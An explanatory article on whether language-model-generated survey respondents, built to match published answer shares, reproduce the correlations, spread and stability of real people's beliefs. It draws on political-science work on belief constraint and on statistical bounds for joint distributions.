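# Do Simulated Populations Built from Survey Marginals Reproduce the Structure of Individual Beliefs?

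## Surveys, answer shares and simulated respondents

A simulated population is a set of survey respondents whose answers a language model generated. A researcher describes a person to the model, asks a survey question, records the answer, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of people. Social scientists also call this a silicon sample. Researchers usually test such a sample by checking whether each answer gets the same percentage as in a real survey, and many adjust their samples until the percentages match. A sample that passes this test may still differ from the public in other respects, such as which opinions tend to occur in the same person.

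In June 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 3,488 adults about artificial intelligence. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of them used AI chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. Of the same respondents, 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 37% felt both equally, and 9% were more excited. Pew publishes such results in a topline, a document that lists the percentage for each answer to each question (Pew Research Center, 2026).

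If 52% of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI and 34% use it for their health, the share who do both could be anywhere from 0% to 34%. Pew Research Center can calculate the actual share because it has each person's answers to both questions. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 21% of the more concerned group used chatbots for health, compared with 60% of the more excited group. This means that about 11% of all adults were more concerned and used chatbots for health. Pew also reports a rate of 45% among people who felt equally concerned and excited, which is enough to fill in a table of health use by attitude toward AI.

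| Feeling about AI | Uses chatbots for health | Does not | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned | 11% | 41% | 52% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 17% | 20% | 37% |
| More excited | 5% | 4% | 9% |
| All adults | 34% | 66% | 100% |

(The six inner figures are products of rounded percentages, and about 2% of adults fall in none of the three rows, so the columns do not add up exactly.)

The figures along the bottom and right-hand edges are marginals, or answer shares. Each is the proportion of the population giving a particular answer to one question. The six inner figures make up the joint distribution, which is the proportion of people giving each complete combination of answers. These two questions have only six combinations, but ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024. Computing a joint distribution generally requires linked responses, which are records of all the answers each person gave.

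A crosstab reports answer shares separately for each group, which gives more detail than a topline but less than the full records. In Pew's crosstab by age, for instance, 44% of adults under 30 use chatbots for health, compared with 17% of those 65 and over. The crosstab by feeling about AI revealed the overlap in the example because Pew had used one of the two questions to form the groups. Such a crosstab covers only a small share of the possible pairs of questions, since a survey of 100 questions contains 4,950. A reader who has crosstabs by age, race and education knows how each answer varies with those traits, but not how the answers vary with one another.

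Two more terms belong to the simulation. A persona is the description of a person that a language model is told to answer as, for example a woman in her thirties living in the United States. A cell is a group of people who share the same values of the chosen background traits, here all American women in their thirties. Real people in one cell disagree about a great deal. Simulated people in one cell may all have the same persona, so any differences among them have to come from somewhere else. (A "digital twin", the sort of simulation that *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) examines, starts instead from detailed data about one particular person.)

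### From persona to answer

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. This is the conditional distribution p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), where x₁, …, xₙ₋₁ are the tokens so far. To simulate a respondent, a researcher gives the model a text made up of a persona and a question. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) ended one of their prompts with "In 2016, I voted for" and recorded the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Because several tokens can express the same choice ("Donald", "Trump", "TRUMP"), they added up the probabilities for each candidate and rescaled the two totals to sum to one.

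The researcher must then turn the model's probabilities over the options into an answer. Suppose the model puts 51% on one candidate and 49% on the other. Drawing answers at random with these probabilities gives about 51 votes to 49 among a hundred respondents with this persona, while always taking the most probable option gives 100 to 0. A setting called temperature moves the model between these two procedures. At 1 it draws in proportion to the probabilities, and near 0 it almost always returns the most probable option. When Argyle and colleagues set the temperature to 0.001 and had the model fill in each respondent's race, it answered "white" for every one.

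The researcher can also force the model to pick from a fixed list, ask it to state a percentage for each option, or let it write freely and classify the text afterwards. *QSTN* (2025), a software framework for putting questionnaires to language models, supports all three. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods over 32 million simulated responses and found large differences. Forcing a choice was best overall at predicting individuals' answers, while asking for percentages came closest to the distribution of answers within groups.

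Simulating a whole questionnaire also requires deciding whether the model sees its earlier answers. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) points out that in most earlier work, researchers asked each question separately. The prompt then contains the persona but none of the "respondent's" previous answers. This pairs answers at random within a cell, so a simulated woman in her thirties gives an answer about chatbots that has no bearing on her answer about AI in general.

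### *Out of One, Many*

The idea of surveying a language model in place of people owes most to Argyle and colleagues at Brigham Young University, whose paper appeared in *Political Analysis* in 2023. They argued that GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, contained many slants, rather than the single slant that critics of such models described at the time. In their view, each slant resembled the outlook of some part of the population, and a suitable persona could elicit the right one.

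Argyle and colleagues used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for the degree to which "patterns of relationships between ideas, attitudes, and socio-cultural contexts" in a model mirror those in human groups. Because the definition concerns relationships, a model could reproduce every answer share in a survey without satisfying it. They proposed four criteria. Readers should be unable to tell generated responses from human ones (the "social science Turing test"). Readers should also be able to infer the persona's background from the response ("backward continuity"). The response should follow naturally from the persona in form, tone and content ("forward continuity"). Finally, the generated data should show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data do ("pattern correspondence"). They set no numerical thresholds for these criteria and asked instead for repeated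 support across data sources, measures and groups.

In their first study, on free text, GPT-3 used the backgrounds of 2,107 real survey respondents to list four words describing each party's supporters. Hired evaluators, 2,873 in total, judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be written by humans.

The other two studies used the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters. One built each persona from up to ten facts about a real respondent and used GPT-3 to predict that person's presidential vote. The predicted Republican share was 39.1% for 2012 (40.4% in the survey), 43.2% for 2016 (47.7% in the survey) and 47.2% for 2020 (41.2% in the survey). The predictions matched individual respondents' reported votes in 85% to 89% of cases. But the ten facts included ideology and party identification, which make a strong partisan's vote easy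 to predict. The match was 97% for strong partisans and at most 62% for independents who leaned to neither party. For those independents it was 53% in 2020, only slightly better than chance.

Argyle and colleagues came closest to testing the structure of belief. They used twelve items from the 2016 ANES, including age, religion, patriotism, party, ideology and vote. They gave GPT-3 a mock interview containing a real respondent's answers to eleven of the items and had it supply the twelfth, repeating this with each item in turn as the missing one. They then measured how strongly each pair of items was associated in the human and GPT-3 data, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (one answer gives no information about the other) to 1. GPT-3's values differed from the human ones by −0.026 on average, a correspondence they called "stunning".

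That average uses signed differences, so overstatements and understatements cancel out. In the paper's full tables, individual differences ranged from −0.24 to +0.17. The four strongest associations in the human data were all weaker in GPT-3's data. The association between party and vote, for example, fell from 0.48 to 0.37. Attending church and talking about politics were practically unrelated among real respondents, at 0.01, but their association in GPT-3's data was 0.14 or 0.18, depending on which of the two answers GPT-3 had supplied.

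The design also made the task easier for GPT-3. Each association paired a generated answer with a real one, and the model had eleven true facts about the person. An appendix reports similar patterns between pairs of generated answers, but GPT-3 had also produced each of those from a real person's other answers. Most users of simulated populations want a full set of answers generated from a few background traits, which is much harder than filling in one missing answer. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check in this study whether the generated answers matched each individual's real ones.

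The answer shares in the same study were far off. GPT-3's simulated respondents were 76% male, compared with 48% of real respondents, and 52% of its simulated voters chose "someone else" for president, compared with 8% of real voters. So associations can look roughly right while the shares are badly wrong. The more common worry now is that the shares will be right and the associations wrong, and recent tests are harder. Kumagae and Kaneko had six language models generate complete sets of 100 answers from background traits and a few of the simulated respondent's earlier replies. No model's respondents were as close to the real ones as a second sample of real people was. In the main experiments, all six models did worse than a procedure that draws each answer separately from the human shares.

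Argyle and colleagues suggested modest uses, such as piloting question wording or finding relationships worth studying in people. Low cost was part of the appeal, since the word-list study took $29 in model fees. Use has since spread well beyond that. Recht (2026) mentions several startups and hundreds of papers in *Frontiers in Making up People*, a sceptical set of notes for a graduate seminar on forecasting. Kumagae and Kaneko list applications including opinion polling, market research, social science experiments and gauging the reactions of groups that are hard to recruit. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) describes focus groups of synthetic voters that political campaigns can now consult, and *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) examines whether personas can mimic respondents in polling before the 2026 midterm elections. Some pollsters reject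 the method. Pew Research Center (2026) states that it does not use AI to create or model public opinion. Its researchers have tested the method, and *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that synthetic surveys did a poor job of estimating the public mood.

### What "built from marginals" covers

A builder can use a table of answer shares at three points. The first is the prompt, which might state that 52% of adults are more concerned than excited about AI before asking the model to answer as one of them. The second is training, where the builder adjusts the model until its probabilities over the options approach the survey's percentages. The third is after the model has answered, when the builder can change or reweight the simulated answers until their shares match the survey's, a step known as calibration. All three count here as building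 from marginals, and one project may combine them.

Argyle and colleagues also wrote of correcting "skewed marginals", but they meant something else. The people whose writing trained GPT-3 are not a cross-section of voters, so the researchers took their personas from the ANES sample. If V is the vote and B a person's background, the simulated share is

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B), summed over all backgrounds B,

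and their correction replaces only P(B), the mix of backgrounds. The answers still come from the model's own P(V | B), and no one has told it how the real vote went.

If a builder used the answer shares to create a population, a close match to those shares is weak evidence that the population is realistic. Information about how answers combine within a person has to come from the persona or from what the model learned from its training text. Even without a language model, drawing each answer independently from the published percentages would produce a population whose shares are correct, apart from sampling error, but whose members hold random combinations of opinions. In the Pew example, about 18% of such a population would be worried health users (34% of 52%), compared with the real figure of 11%.

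### What the shares leave to be checked

Matching a survey's answer shares does not establish three other properties of a simulated population. One is correlation, or whether answers that go together in real people also go together in simulated ones. Pew's more excited respondents used chatbots for health almost three times as often as the more concerned. A simulation could match the shares for both questions and still show no gap between these groups, or a reversed one.

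Another is heterogeneity, or how much people within a group differ. Imagine a country split evenly between two parties, with opinion on some issue divided 50–50 inside each. A simulation in which every member of one party says yes and every member of the other says no would still report 50% support. Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, note that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to give some answers almost unanimously. Recht complains that language models make all computer science professors in their forties who write a blog respond alike, though he wonders whether the fault lies with the model or with the questions people ask it.

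The last is coherence, meaning whether a respondent's answers fit together and stay much the same when a question is repeated. *America's Abortion Quandary* (Pew Research Center, 2022) reports a survey that asked Americans how well each of six statements about abortion reflected their views. Of those surveyed, 72% accepted at least somewhat that the decision should belong solely to the pregnant woman, and 56% that a fetus is a person with rights. A third accepted both. A simulated population should contain about the same share of people who accept both, even if many readers see a contradiction, because real people gave these answers.

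## Choosing which features of belief structure to check

Real people's beliefs are only partly consistent, as the abortion survey showed, so anyone building a simulated population needs to know how consistent they are, and in what sense. Political scientists have argued about this since the 1960s, and their dispute shows how measuring consistency can go wrong.

### Constraint

Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, asked how far an ordinary citizen's opinions form a system. He called the connection between opinions constraint and gave the term two senses. Static constraint is how well an observer could predict a person's other opinions from one of them. For example, someone who opposes expanding Social Security probably also opposes federal aid to education. Dynamic constraint is the probability that a change in one opinion would require the person to change another.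 Researchers who write only "constraint" usually mean the static kind.

Converse thought that most constraint was social rather than logical. In his account, a few people combine opinions into packages, and their audiences learn "what goes with what", often without learning why. People who miss this information can hold combinations of opinions that politicians would find odd. For instance, American adults who wanted more government welfare services tended to be more insistent on cutting taxes.

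To see how much constraint varied, Converse compared 1958 congressional candidates with a national sample of the electorate from the same year. Both groups answered similar questions on seven issues. He calculated the association between each pair of issues, on a scale from −1 to 1, and averaged the absolute values. Pairs of domestic issues averaged 0.53 among the candidates and 0.23 among the public. Pairs of one domestic and one foreign issue averaged 0.25 among the candidates and 0.11 among the public, and pairs of an issue and party preference averaged 0.39 and 0.11.

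Some associations also ran in opposite directions among candidates and the public. Candidates who favoured federal aid to education tended to be internationalists, as a newspaper reader of the time would have guessed, but members of the public who favoured it tended to be less internationalist. A builder therefore needs to check a simulated population's correlations against a human survey, because an educated guess about which opinions belong together is likely to describe politicians better than voters.

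### Are unstable answers opinions at all?

Low correlations across people do not prove that individuals lack organised beliefs, because each person might have a tightly connected system of their own, and these systems might differ too much for a common pattern to appear. Converse raised this objection himself and tested it with a panel, a survey that interviews the same people repeatedly. If people had such personal systems, their answers should have stayed the same. On a typical issue, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews roughly two years apart, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Converse estimated from voting records that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have done so.

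If opinions drift gradually, a person's second answer should predict the third better than the first answer does. In the third round of interviews, it did no better. Converse concluded that the public was a mixture of people with fixed opinions and people who answered at random. This "black and white" model fitted almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electricity, and somewhat less well for other issues. For the typical issue, it would imply that about 30% of people have a fixed opinion and 70% answer at random, since half of the 70% would choose the same side twice by chance (30% + 35% = 65%, or 13 in 20). Political scientists call these random answers non-attitudes.

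Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, instead attributed the inconsistency in Converse's data to vague questions and answer categories. He treated each answer as a true opinion plus an error caused by that vagueness. When he corrected for the estimated error, nearly all the inconsistency disappeared. He also noted that Converse had reworded the questions for the congressional candidates, which weakens the comparison between them and the public.

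The pattern across the three interviews fits Achen's account as well as Converse's. If true opinions never change and every answer carries a fresh error, answers from any two interviews will correlate equally, however far apart the interviews are. Converse and Achen disagree about who produces the errors. Converse attributed them to people without opinions, and found that answers were much more stable among people who had shown an interest in the issue elsewhere in the interview. Achen found only slight differences among respondents in how well they understood the questions. Both sides agree that most of the instability is random. Zaller and Feldman (1992) note that researchers cannot distinguish real change from random fluctuation with only two interviews, but that panels with three and five interviews indicate that almost all instability is random.

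Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged answers to many questions on the same broad subject, so that errors in individual answers tended to cancel out. The averages were far more stable than single answers, which suggests that many people do have real opinions on broad subjects, even if any one question captures them poorly. This is still disputed, and Coppock and Green (2020), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, cite a 2019 estimate by Freeder, Lenz and Turney that only about 20% to 40% of the American public hold constrained opinions. They also cite evidence that constraint has grown since Converse's day, so his figures are a poor target for a simulation of today's public.

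A population that stands in for survey respondents should give the answers that respondents give, including the unstable ones, so its builder does not have to settle this dispute. But the builder needs to know how much noise those answers contain, because noise weakens every correlation.

### How noise weakens a correlation

The reliability of a question is the share of the variation in its answers that reflects lasting differences between people. The rest is error. If the errors in two answers are unrelated to each other and to the opinions, then

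observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of question A × reliability of question B).

Suppose two opinions have a true correlation of 0.5 and each question has a reliability of 0.6. The observed correlation is 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.30. This weakening is called attenuation, and dividing 0.30 by 0.6 reverses it. The correction fails if the errors in the two answers are related, for example because some people agree with every statement they hear. Achen thought this habit was unlikely to explain his results, because in the two pairs of issues with the highest corrected correlations, a consistent person had to agree with one statement and disagree with the other.

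If a model produces respondents whose opinions also correlate at 0.5 but whose answers never waver, their answers will correlate at 0.5, compared with 0.30 in the human survey. The model will seem to have exaggerated how closely the opinions are connected, when its actual error is in the noise. The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If the simulated opinions correlate at 0.8, far too high, a builder can add randomness until reliability falls to 0.375 and the observed correlation is again 0.30, but the respondents will be too uniform in their underlying views and too erratic in their answers. For this reason, *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compares methods of simulation at equal levels of reliability.

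### Following a party without a consistent set of views

Knowing a person's party does little to make up for weak connections between issues, because party is also only weakly correlated with issue positions. *Partisans without Constraint* (Baldassarri and Gelman, 2008) examined 47 issues in the American National Election Studies from 1972 to 2004. The average correlation was 0.17 between an issue and party identification and 0.15 between two issues. The correlation with party rose by 0.05 per decade, while the correlation between issues rose by only 0.02 per decade.

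Baldassarri and Gelman conclude that after the parties moved apart, voters sorted themselves into parties more accurately but did not become much more consistent across issues. In 2004, 85% of Republicans either did not call themselves conservative or took a non-conservative position on at least one of three issues (abortion, affirmative action and health insurance). Single questions understate how closely people's views on different issues are connected, as the work of Ansolabehere and colleagues would predict, and Baldassarri and Gelman confirm in a note that averaging questions raises the correlations between topics. Still, a simulated Republican who takes the party's side on every issue would be atypical.

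Correlations also affect how divided a population is, even when the distribution of answers to each question stays the same. Baldassarri and Gelman illustrate this with four opinions, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If every pair has correlation r, the average of a person's four opinions has variance (1 + 3r)/4. About 10% of people have an average above 1 or below −1 when r = 0.15, and about 21% do when r = 0.5. A simulation with the higher correlation would therefore contain about twice as many people with extreme overall views as one with the lower correlation, even though both would have the same answer shares.

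### Measuring structure in linked responses

The basic tool is the person-level correlation matrix, a table showing how strongly the answers to each pair of questions go together across individuals. Most survey questions offer only a few ordered options, which weakens the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Polychoric correlation corrects for this by estimating the correlation between the continuous opinions assumed to underlie the answers, which are taken to follow a joint normal distribution. For example, if two yes-or-no questions each divide the public evenly and a third of people say yes to both, the Pearson correlation is 0.33 but the polychoric correlation is 0.5. Unreliable answers still weaken the polychoric correlation.

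A builder learns more from averages over the matrix by separating pairs of questions on the same subject from pairs on different subjects. In Baldassarri and Gelman's data, the average correlation was 0.23 within a subject area and 0.12 between areas. Bang and colleagues also report the two kinds separately, since a model can connect unrelated issues too strongly while getting closely related ones roughly right.

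Several measures summarize the whole matrix in one number. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) uses two of them to compare language models with the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey.

- The variance share of the first principal component shows how much of the variation in all the answers a single dimension can summarise. It equals the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix divided by the number of questions.
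- Effective dependence measures how far the answers depend on one another in any pattern, including patterns outside the main dimension. Its usual form is 1 − |R|^(1/J), where |R| is the determinant of the correlation matrix and J is the number of questions. It is 0 when all the answers are uncorrelated and 1 when some answers perfectly determine another.

Cronbach's alpha is an older measure of how strongly answers to several questions on one subject vary together. For standardised answers it equals J·r̄ / (1 + (J − 1)·r̄), where J is the number of questions and r̄ is the average correlation between them. Alpha rises with J, so ten economic questions with an average correlation of only 0.25 (the average in Baldassarri and Gelman's data) have an alpha of 0.77. Ansolabehere and colleagues relied on the same effect when they averaged answers across questions.

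Four invented sets of ten questions show how the measures can disagree.

| Correlations among ten questions | Average correlation | First component's share | Effective dependence | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | 0 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| All 0.15 | 0.15 | 24% | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 within two groups of five, zero between them | 0.22 | 30% | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| All 0.5 | 0.50 | 55% | 0.36 | 0.91 |

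The two groups of questions have an alpha of 0.74, which many researchers would accept as evidence of a single scale, even though opinions in one group are unrelated to opinions in the other. Replacing the two groups with one large group nearly doubles the first component's share but raises effective dependence much less. A builder who reports only one of these numbers could fail to notice that the simulated population lacks a second dimension.

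Belief network analysis keeps more of the detail. It treats each question as a point in a network and each correlation as a link, and stronger correlations make shorter links. An opinion is central if many of the shortest routes between other opinions pass through it. For example, if the length of a link is 1/r², the direct link between two issues that correlate at 0.2 is 25 units long. If both issues correlate at 0.5 with ideological identity, the route through ideology is only 4 + 4 = 8 units long. A simulation with the right average correlation could still have the wrong opinion at its centre. In *A "broken egg" of US political beliefs*, Chen, Speer and colleagues (2025) argue that such networks represent left–right divisions poorly. They favour response-item networks, in which each answer option is a separate point.

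### Measuring spread and stability

Within-group spread is the standard deviation of answers among people in the same group, such as one party. Bang and colleagues report it along with the share of variation that party identification explains and the gap between the parties' average answers. In Baldassarri and Gelman's data, party identification had a 0.17 correlation with answers on an average issue, so it explained only about 3% of the variation (0.17 squared).

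Test-retest reliability is the correlation between the answers that the same respondents give when asked twice. Bang and colleagues calculate it for simulated respondents by dividing the variance of personas' average answers by the total variance. Suppose half the personas say yes 90% of the time and the other half say yes 10% of the time. Overall, 50% of answers are yes and reliability is 0.64. If every persona said yes half the time, the share of yes answers would still be 50%, but reliability would be zero. For people, Bang and colleagues use correlations between two interviews, ten days apart in one survey and two years apart in another. Some people change their minds between interviews, so these figures understate how reliable the human answers are.

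### Correlation across people, across groups and over time

A person-level correlation can differ greatly from a group-level correlation, which is calculated from group averages. For example, support for each of two policies might be 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60% across five equal-sized age groups, from youngest to oldest, with the two answers unrelated within each group. The group averages would then have a correlation of 1, but the correlation across individuals would be only 0.02. A simulated population that matched the crosstabs by age would reproduce the group-level correlation even if its individuals combined opinions unrealistically.

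Neither correlation shows how one person's opinions move together over time. Americans who support abortion rights also tend to oppose the death penalty, but such a pattern in society need not match the connections in any individual's mind, as Grossmann explains in *How we connect our political beliefs* when introducing research by the psychologist Mark Brandt. Converse had acknowledged that his own correlations had the same limit, so he turned to the panel.

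An ordinary cross-sectional survey interviews each person once, so it cannot separate the two patterns. Each answer combines the person's usual position with a temporary departure from it. If departures average out to zero for each person, the covariance between two answers across the sample (their correlation before rescaling) is

covariance of usual positions + covariance of temporary departures.

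The survey gives only the sum of the between-person and within-person parts of an association. With the between-person part listed first, a total of 0.30 could be 0.30 + 0, 0.20 + 0.10, or 0.40 − 0.10. In the last case, people who usually favour one policy also tend to favour the other, but when a given person comes to favour one more, they tend to favour the other less. Brandt and Morgan (2021), in *Between-person methods provide limited insight about within-person belief systems*, call cross-sectional data an "unobservable mixture" of the two kinds of variation and use repeated interviews instead.

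With enough interviews per person, a researcher can subtract each person's average answer and correlate what remains, but the result can still mislead. *Towards a Unified Framework* (Voelkle, 2014) lists four common reasons why patterns within and between people differ: carry-over from one occasion to the next, differences between subgroups, linear trends and cycles. For example, if a whole country gradually becomes more liberal on two issues, many people's opinions on both will shift together even if neither opinion affects the other.

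Researchers need an experiment to find out whether changing one opinion changes another. Coppock and Green gave randomly chosen people information that bore directly on one issue, then measured their opinions on that issue and on related ones. If only the targeted opinion moves, the experiment shows no sign of dynamic constraint. The result is ambiguous if related opinions move too, because the information may have affected them directly. The targeted opinions moved, but related opinions changed little or not at all, even among political elites whose views were highly consistent. A simulated population with realistic correlations may therefore still be a poor guide to how persuasion on one issue would affect opinion on others.

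The data a builder needs depend on which of these features the population has to reproduce.

| Feature | Data needed | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that go together across people | Linked responses from one survey | Person-level correlation matrix, polychoric for ordered answers |
| Strength of the main dimension of opinion | Linked responses from one survey | Variance share of the first principal component |
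| Dependence among all answers | Linked responses from one survey | Effective dependence |
| Opinions that connect the others | Linked responses from one survey | Centrality in a belief network |
| Consistency on one subject | Linked responses to several questions on that subject | Cronbach's alpha |
| Differences between and within groups | Crosstabs with the full range of answers | Gap between group averages, within-group standard deviation, variance share explained by group |
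| Group averages that go together | Crosstabs covering many groups | Group-level correlation |
| Stability of a person's answers | Two interviews with the same people, or at least three to separate real change from error | Test-retest reliability |
| Opinions that move together within a person | Many interviews with the same people | Correlation of departures from each person's average |
| Effect of changing one opinion on another | A randomised experiment that measures both opinions | Change in the opinion that the experiment did not target |

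## Working out what answer shares determine

Most measures of belief structure require each respondent's answers to several questions, but someone building a simulated population often has only a topline and a few crosstabs. These percentages rule out only some joint distributions. Before generating any respondents, the builder can calculate how much the remaining ones can differ.

### Same shares, different populations

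*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) proves with two yes-or-no questions that answer shares do not determine the joint distribution of answers. In one population, half the people say yes to both questions and half say no to both. In another, half say yes only to the first question and half only to the second. Every answer has a 50% share in both populations, yet no combination of answers occurs in both.

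This can also happen when the shares are not 50%. Suppose one person says yes only to the first question and another says yes only to the second. If they swap their answers to the second question, one of them now says yes to both and the other says no to both. The totals for each question stay the same, but the joint distribution changes. A population usually allows many such swaps.

### Fréchet bounds

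The swaps have to stop when no suitable pair of people is left, which puts limits on the joint distribution. If a share p of the population says yes to one question and a share q says yes to another, then

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ share saying yes to both ≤ min(p, q).

The upper limit holds because everyone who says yes to both questions is included in the smaller of p and q. For the lower limit, adding p and q counts people twice if they say yes to both. Subtracting the share who say yes to both gives the share who say yes to at least one question, which cannot exceed 100%. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds after Maurice Fréchet, who derived them in 1935, although George Boole's work on logic had already implied them.

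If 60% say yes to the first question and 50% to the second, between 10% and 50% say yes to both. The correlation between two yes-or-no answers is

(share saying yes to both − pq) / √(p(1 − p) · q(1 − q)),

so here it lies between −0.82 and +0.82. It cannot reach 1, because the two shares differ and at least 10% of people must therefore answer the questions differently. Apart from excluding these extremes, the shares reveal nothing about whether the two opinions go together.

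The distance between the bounds equals the smallest of p, q, 1 − p and 1 − q, which is 40 percentage points in this example. The bounds are narrow only when nearly everyone gives the same answer to at least one of the questions. Pollsters tend to ask about issues people disagree about, so wide bounds are common.

### Adding a crosstab

Now suppose the same population is split evenly between two parties, and the builder has a crosstab by party. In party A, 90% say yes to the first question and 80% to the second. In party B, 30% and 20% do. The builder can apply the Fréchet bounds within each party and average the results. Suppose also that 74% of party A and 10% of party B say yes to both, though the builder lacks the linked responses that would show this.

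| | Yes to first | Yes to second | Lowest possible share for both | Highest possible share for both | Share for both if answers are unrelated within parties | True share for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 90% | 80% | 70% | 80% | 72% | 74% |
| Party B | 30% | 20% | 0% | 20% | 6% | 10% |
| Everyone | 60% | 50% | 35% | 50% | 39% | 42% |
| Correlation among everyone | | | +0.20 | +0.82 | +0.37 | +0.49 |

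Unlike the overall shares, the crosstab shows that the correlation must be positive, but it could still be anywhere from weak to very strong. Assuming that the two answers are unrelated within each party (conditional independence) gives a correlation of 0.37, while the true figure is 0.49.

This example overstates how informative crosstabs are, because the invented parties differ by 60 points on both questions. In Baldassarri and Gelman's data, an issue's average correlation with party identification was only 0.17. If the two parties are equal in size and an issue divides the country evenly, that correlation means 58.5% support in one party and 41.5% in the other. For two such issues, both more popular in the same party, the crosstabs are consistent with any correlation between the issues from −0.66 to +1. Assuming conditional independence gives 0.03 (0.17 squared), while the average correlation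 between two issues in the real data was 0.15. A population built from party crosstabs alone, with answers drawn separately within each party, would therefore have lost about four-fifths of the typical correlation between issues.

### Splitting the covariance

The law of total covariance shows exactly which part of an association a crosstab supplies. For two answers X and Y and a grouping G,

Cov(X, Y) = Cov(E[X | G], E[Y | G]) + E[Cov(X, Y | G)].

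The first term is the covariance between the group averages. The second is the average covariance among people in the same group.

In the two-party example, the total covariance is 0.42 − 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.12. Party A is 30 points above the overall share on both questions and party B is 30 points below, so the part between parties is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The covariance is 0.74 − 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.02 within party A and 0.10 − 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.04 within party B, for an average of 0.03.

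Any simulation that matches the crosstab reproduces the 0.09. The 0.03 does not appear in the crosstab, and conditional independence sets it to zero. Dividing 0.09 by 0.245, the denominator of the correlation formula, gives the 0.37 in the table.

The two parties' averages have a correlation of 1, but only because a straight line can always pass through two points. With more groups, the group-level correlation can take other values, but the crosstab still determines it completely.

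### Twenty questions

The amount of information missing from the answer shares grows quickly with the number of questions. Twenty yes-or-no questions have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations of answers. The shares of people giving each combination must add up to 100%, so describing the joint distribution takes 1,048,575 separate numbers. The marginals provide 20 of them. Knowing how many people say yes to both questions in every pair would provide another 190, leaving more than a million undetermined.

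Nor can linked responses fill in all the rest. A survey of 10,000 people can contain at most 10,000 different combinations, less than 1% of those possible. Anyone who describes the whole joint distribution has to simplify, for example by assuming that the 20 shares and 190 pairwise associations are enough. (A Gaussian copula, a statistical generator that involves no language model, rests on an assumption of this kind.)

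Answer shares and pairwise correlations together still don't determine how many people hold a particular set of three opinions. Suppose half of a population says yes to each of three questions, and no two answers are correlated. In one such population, all eight combinations of answers are equally common, so 12.5% of people say yes to all three. In another, a quarter of people say no to everything and the rest say yes to exactly two questions, with each of the three possible pairs equally common, so nobody says yes to all three. A builder who needs the number of people holding a particular set of three opinions has to check it directly.

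### Inferring individuals from group averages

Social scientists have long had to use totals for counties, precincts or states to learn about individuals, a practice called ecological inference. The classic warning against doing this carelessly is Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), which used the 1930 United States census to compare correlations at different levels of aggregation.

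| Correlation with illiteracy | Across individuals | Across 48 states | Across nine regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

The correlation for foreign birth even changes sign. About 10% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3% of native-born people, but immigrants tended to settle where few native-born people were illiterate.

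Robinson explained that the group-level correlation depends only on the marginal totals for each area, while the individual correlation depends on the cells inside each area's table, which the totals do not fix. He linked the two in an equation that amounts to the law of total covariance in terms of correlations. Rearranged, it is

r = η_X η_Y · r_between + √(1 − η_X²) √(1 − η_Y²) · r_within,

where η_X² is the share of the variation in X that lies between groups, η_Y² is the same for Y, r_between is the group-level correlation and r_within is the pooled correlation within groups. In the two-party example, η_X is 0.61, η_Y is 0.60 and r_within is 0.19. The between-group part is 0.61 × 0.60 × 1 = 0.37 and the within-group part is 0.79 × 0.80 × 0.19 = 0.12, which add up to 0.49.

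In Robinson's data, merging states into regions also raised the group-level correlations, though the people were the same. A comparison between simulated and real group-level correlations therefore depends on how coarse the groups are.

#### Goodman's regression

Three years after Robinson's paper, the sociologist Leo Goodman set out conditions under which group totals do reveal individual behaviour. King, Rosen and Tanner (2004), in *Information in Ecological Inference*, describe his approach using race and voter turnout, but it works the same way for two survey answers. Let x be the share of a group that says yes to the first question and y the share that says yes to the second. Then

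y = b·x + c·(1 − x),

where b is the share saying yes to the second question among those who said yes to the first, and c is the share among those who said no. The equation is always true, but each group provides one equation with two unknowns. Goodman showed that fitting a line through many groups gives the right overall values if b and c are unrelated to x.

In the two-party example, the line passes through 20% support for the second option where support for the first is 30%, and through 80% where it is 90%. Extending the line to a group where everyone says yes to the first question gives b = 90%. Extending it to a group where everyone says no gives c = −10%, which is impossible. The true values are b = 70% and c = 20%. The method fails because b differs between the parties, at 82% in party A but only 33% in party B. King and colleagues note that impossible estimates are also frequent in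 real applications.

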